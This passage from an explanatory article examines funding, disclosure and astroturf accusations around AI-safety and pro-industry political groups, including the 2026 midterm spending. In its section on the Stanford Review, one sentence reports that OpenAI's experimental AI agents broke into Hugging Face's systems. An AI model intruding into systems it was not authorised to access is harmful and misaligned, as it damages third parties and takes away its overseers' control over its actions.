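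The question became more important in September 2026, when Anthropic agreed to give METR access to its employees and internal transcripts for eight weeks. If METR listed every major donor's holdings in the companies it evaluates, readers could judge the conflict of interest, though they would also have to look at the evaluations. A shareholder might want favorable reviews of Anthropic's safety, but Bass also accuses the network of promoting fear of AI, and frightening findings about Claude could damage the company.

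### Public First Action's undisclosed donors

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action in 2025 to counter Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) advocacy group, so it does not have to name its donors. According to CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*, Leading the Future's backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm has invested in OpenAI. Brockman and Andreessen would profit if light regulation helped OpenAI, so both networks have donors with a financial interest in the outcome.

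Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. It announced both gifts, whereas Chesapeake Energy's money for the Sierra Club's campaign against coal stayed secret for years. Anthropic said its donations "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026).

Even under that condition, Anthropic's money can increase a group's election spending without reaching a candidate. Suppose a group needs $10 million for public education and $10 million for elections. If Anthropic pays for the education, the group can spend all its other donations on elections. Without Anthropic's money, it would have to divide those donations between the two.

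Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* used the same condition to show that Public First Action had other, undisclosed donors. The group had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs. That money could not have been Anthropic's, and the group had not named any other donor, so it counts as dark money. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors.

Transformer found this ironic, since the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue. It also pointed out that Leading the Future named all of its donors. The criticism is credible partly because of its source. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* discloses that Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder, but at least in this case, that funding did not stop Transformer from criticizing a prominent group on the safety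 side.

Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 openly to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement seemed "pretty standard". It is standard in Washington, but a group that wants AI companies to reveal more than the law requires should expect people to ask the same of it.

Some of the network's donors are public. Amodei gave its super PAC $1 million, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Reports differ on how much his employees gave. Hindustan Times reports that they gave another $2.15 million in one quarter, while InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), citing Bloomberg News, reports that Amodei and five employees gave just over $2.2 million in total.

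Other critics who care about AI safety worry about how few organizations control the campaign. Leicht's *The Flood* describes a bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law in exchange for preempting many other state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan that ignored the bill's safety provisions. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

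Leicht liked the bill but concedes that the group had tactical reasons to hold out for a better one. He is more concerned that politicians who want to try a different approach to safety will expect to be attacked and find nobody else to support them, which is a complaint about elite capture rather than secrecy.

### Industry campaigns that hid their sponsors

The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition came much closer to astroturf than any of these safety groups. It emailed child-safety organizations around the country, asking them to endorse policy proposals. Futurism, citing the *San Francisco Standard*, reports that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition and that organizers had no indication of OpenAI's involvement when they endorsed the proposals. An anonymous organizer called the emails "pretty misleading". At least two organizations withdrew after they found out about OpenAI's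 role.

OpenAI had an obvious financial interest. Futurism says the proposals closely resembled California legislation that the company supported and that would have shielded AI companies from liability. The organizations that signed were real and cared about children's safety, but they didn't know they were helping OpenAI. If the account is accurate, the coalition was a front group. Josh Golin, who runs the nonprofit Fairplay, learned of OpenAI's involvement and declined to join.

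Build American AI is a 501(c)(4) affiliated with Leading the Future, and it does not name its donors. In May 2026 a marketing agency working for it offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. The agency approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, and she wrote about the offer in *WIRED*, according to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry. An agency employee told her that the aim was to shift public debate subtly. Unless a video named the sponsor, viewers could not tell that the influencer had been paid.

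Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets* links the same network to accounts on both sides of the argument. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who worry about AI. The other belonged to "Jonathan Doomer", who claimed to have quit his job to warn people about the technology. Both began posting about AI on the same day, around the time Build American AI started campaigning. Doomer once replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle.

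Matching dates alone would be weak evidence that the same people ran both accounts. Tyler Johnston also runs the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, so he has a side in the dispute. But if the link is right, the network invented a violent opponent whom readers could mistake for a typical safety campaigner, which is worse than inventing supporters.

Johnston had also found Build American AI paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that it hadn't known a vendor was using the service and that it had stopped working with the vendor.

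OpenAI's responsibility for these tactics is uncertain. The company says it has not funded either group and that Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million as a private citizen. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped set up the super PAC but says he is not involved in running it. In June, Build American AI's director named OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a reporter, but OpenAI denied this. Critics can reasonably ask Brockman to object publicly to the fake accounts, but they have less reason to say that OpenAI ordered them.

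### Exposés built on connections

Opponents of AI safety groups also use the word "astroturf", often with much less evidence. The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, called Humans First, which campaigns for AI regulation, an "Effective Altruist (EA) front operation". When the group chose a Republican chair and announced that it would focus on conservatives while its progressive staff formed a separate organization, The Dossier presented this as a confession.

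A group can change its audience without admitting that it has no real supporters. The Dossier bases its funding argument on the fact that the founders of Humans First worked at the Center for AI Safety, which received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. That is a good reason to ask Humans First who pays for it. To show that it was a front, The Dossier would need evidence that Coefficient, or another hidden sponsor, funded or directed Humans First itself.

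The Stanford Review made the broader accusation that effective altruists had planned much of the public response to a series of events in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its experimental AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown, and in September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that went viral. The Review's evidence includes old accounts on an online forum, former employers, marriages and past relationships.

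These connections show that many people in AI safety know one another and rely on the same few donors, but not that anyone planned the response. The Review also points out that *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his warning. That suggests he arranged publicity in advance, as many people do when they resign in protest. It does not make his warning insincere or reveal a hidden sponsor.

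The article also reports that 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the letter. This fits poorly with the article's suspicions, because many of these employees presumably own shares or options in those companies that a slowdown could make less valuable.

### The 2026 elections

AI companies' money became an issue in the midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won control of Congress. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals for the two main networks:

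| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Stricter AI rules | Light federal rules |
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from federal records that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The network's largest general election spending supported Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

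Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, attributes his defeat to "Big Tech's coffers." But Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to stop him. These totals do not support the claim that one side bought the seat, although industry money may still have hurt him, since attacks can work even when the other side spends more.

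After the November results, Bores said that an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". Many winning Democrats had run against technology companies and their donors, but they had also run in a very good year for their party, and many had opposed unpopular data centers. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56 percent called AI and data centers crucial or a major factor in their decision.

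These voters gave their opinion of AI, not of campaign donors. A person who feared losing a job to AI could have voted against Graham without knowing who paid for her ads. The polls also don't show how voters would react to learning that a safety group's funder owned Anthropic shares. Most of Public First's candidates won, although voters who simply disliked AI money should have turned against them too.

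The clearest effects were on the donors. After the Bores race, Brockman faced strong objections from OpenAI's employees and backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. Governor Hickenlooper had responded to similar criticism by asking national gun-control groups to stay out of Colorado.

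Candidates backed by Leading the Future did not always agree with its funders either. The group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then publicly supported state AI regulations that the funders opposed.

The new Congress may investigate technology companies more aggressively. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, promised their chief executives so many subpoenas that they would "need to plant new forests". Bass has asked Congress to investigate METR's funding. Anthropic had already warned investors that its political activity could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

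Safety groups will probably also receive more money. In spring 2027, Anthropic's employees will be able to sell or donate most of their shares, and many will then be rich enough to finance campaigns on their own. Leicht expects them to find only a few established groups ready to take their money. If those groups accept it without naming the donors, critics will have a stronger case against them than against Moskovitz, whose grants and Anthropic investment were already public.
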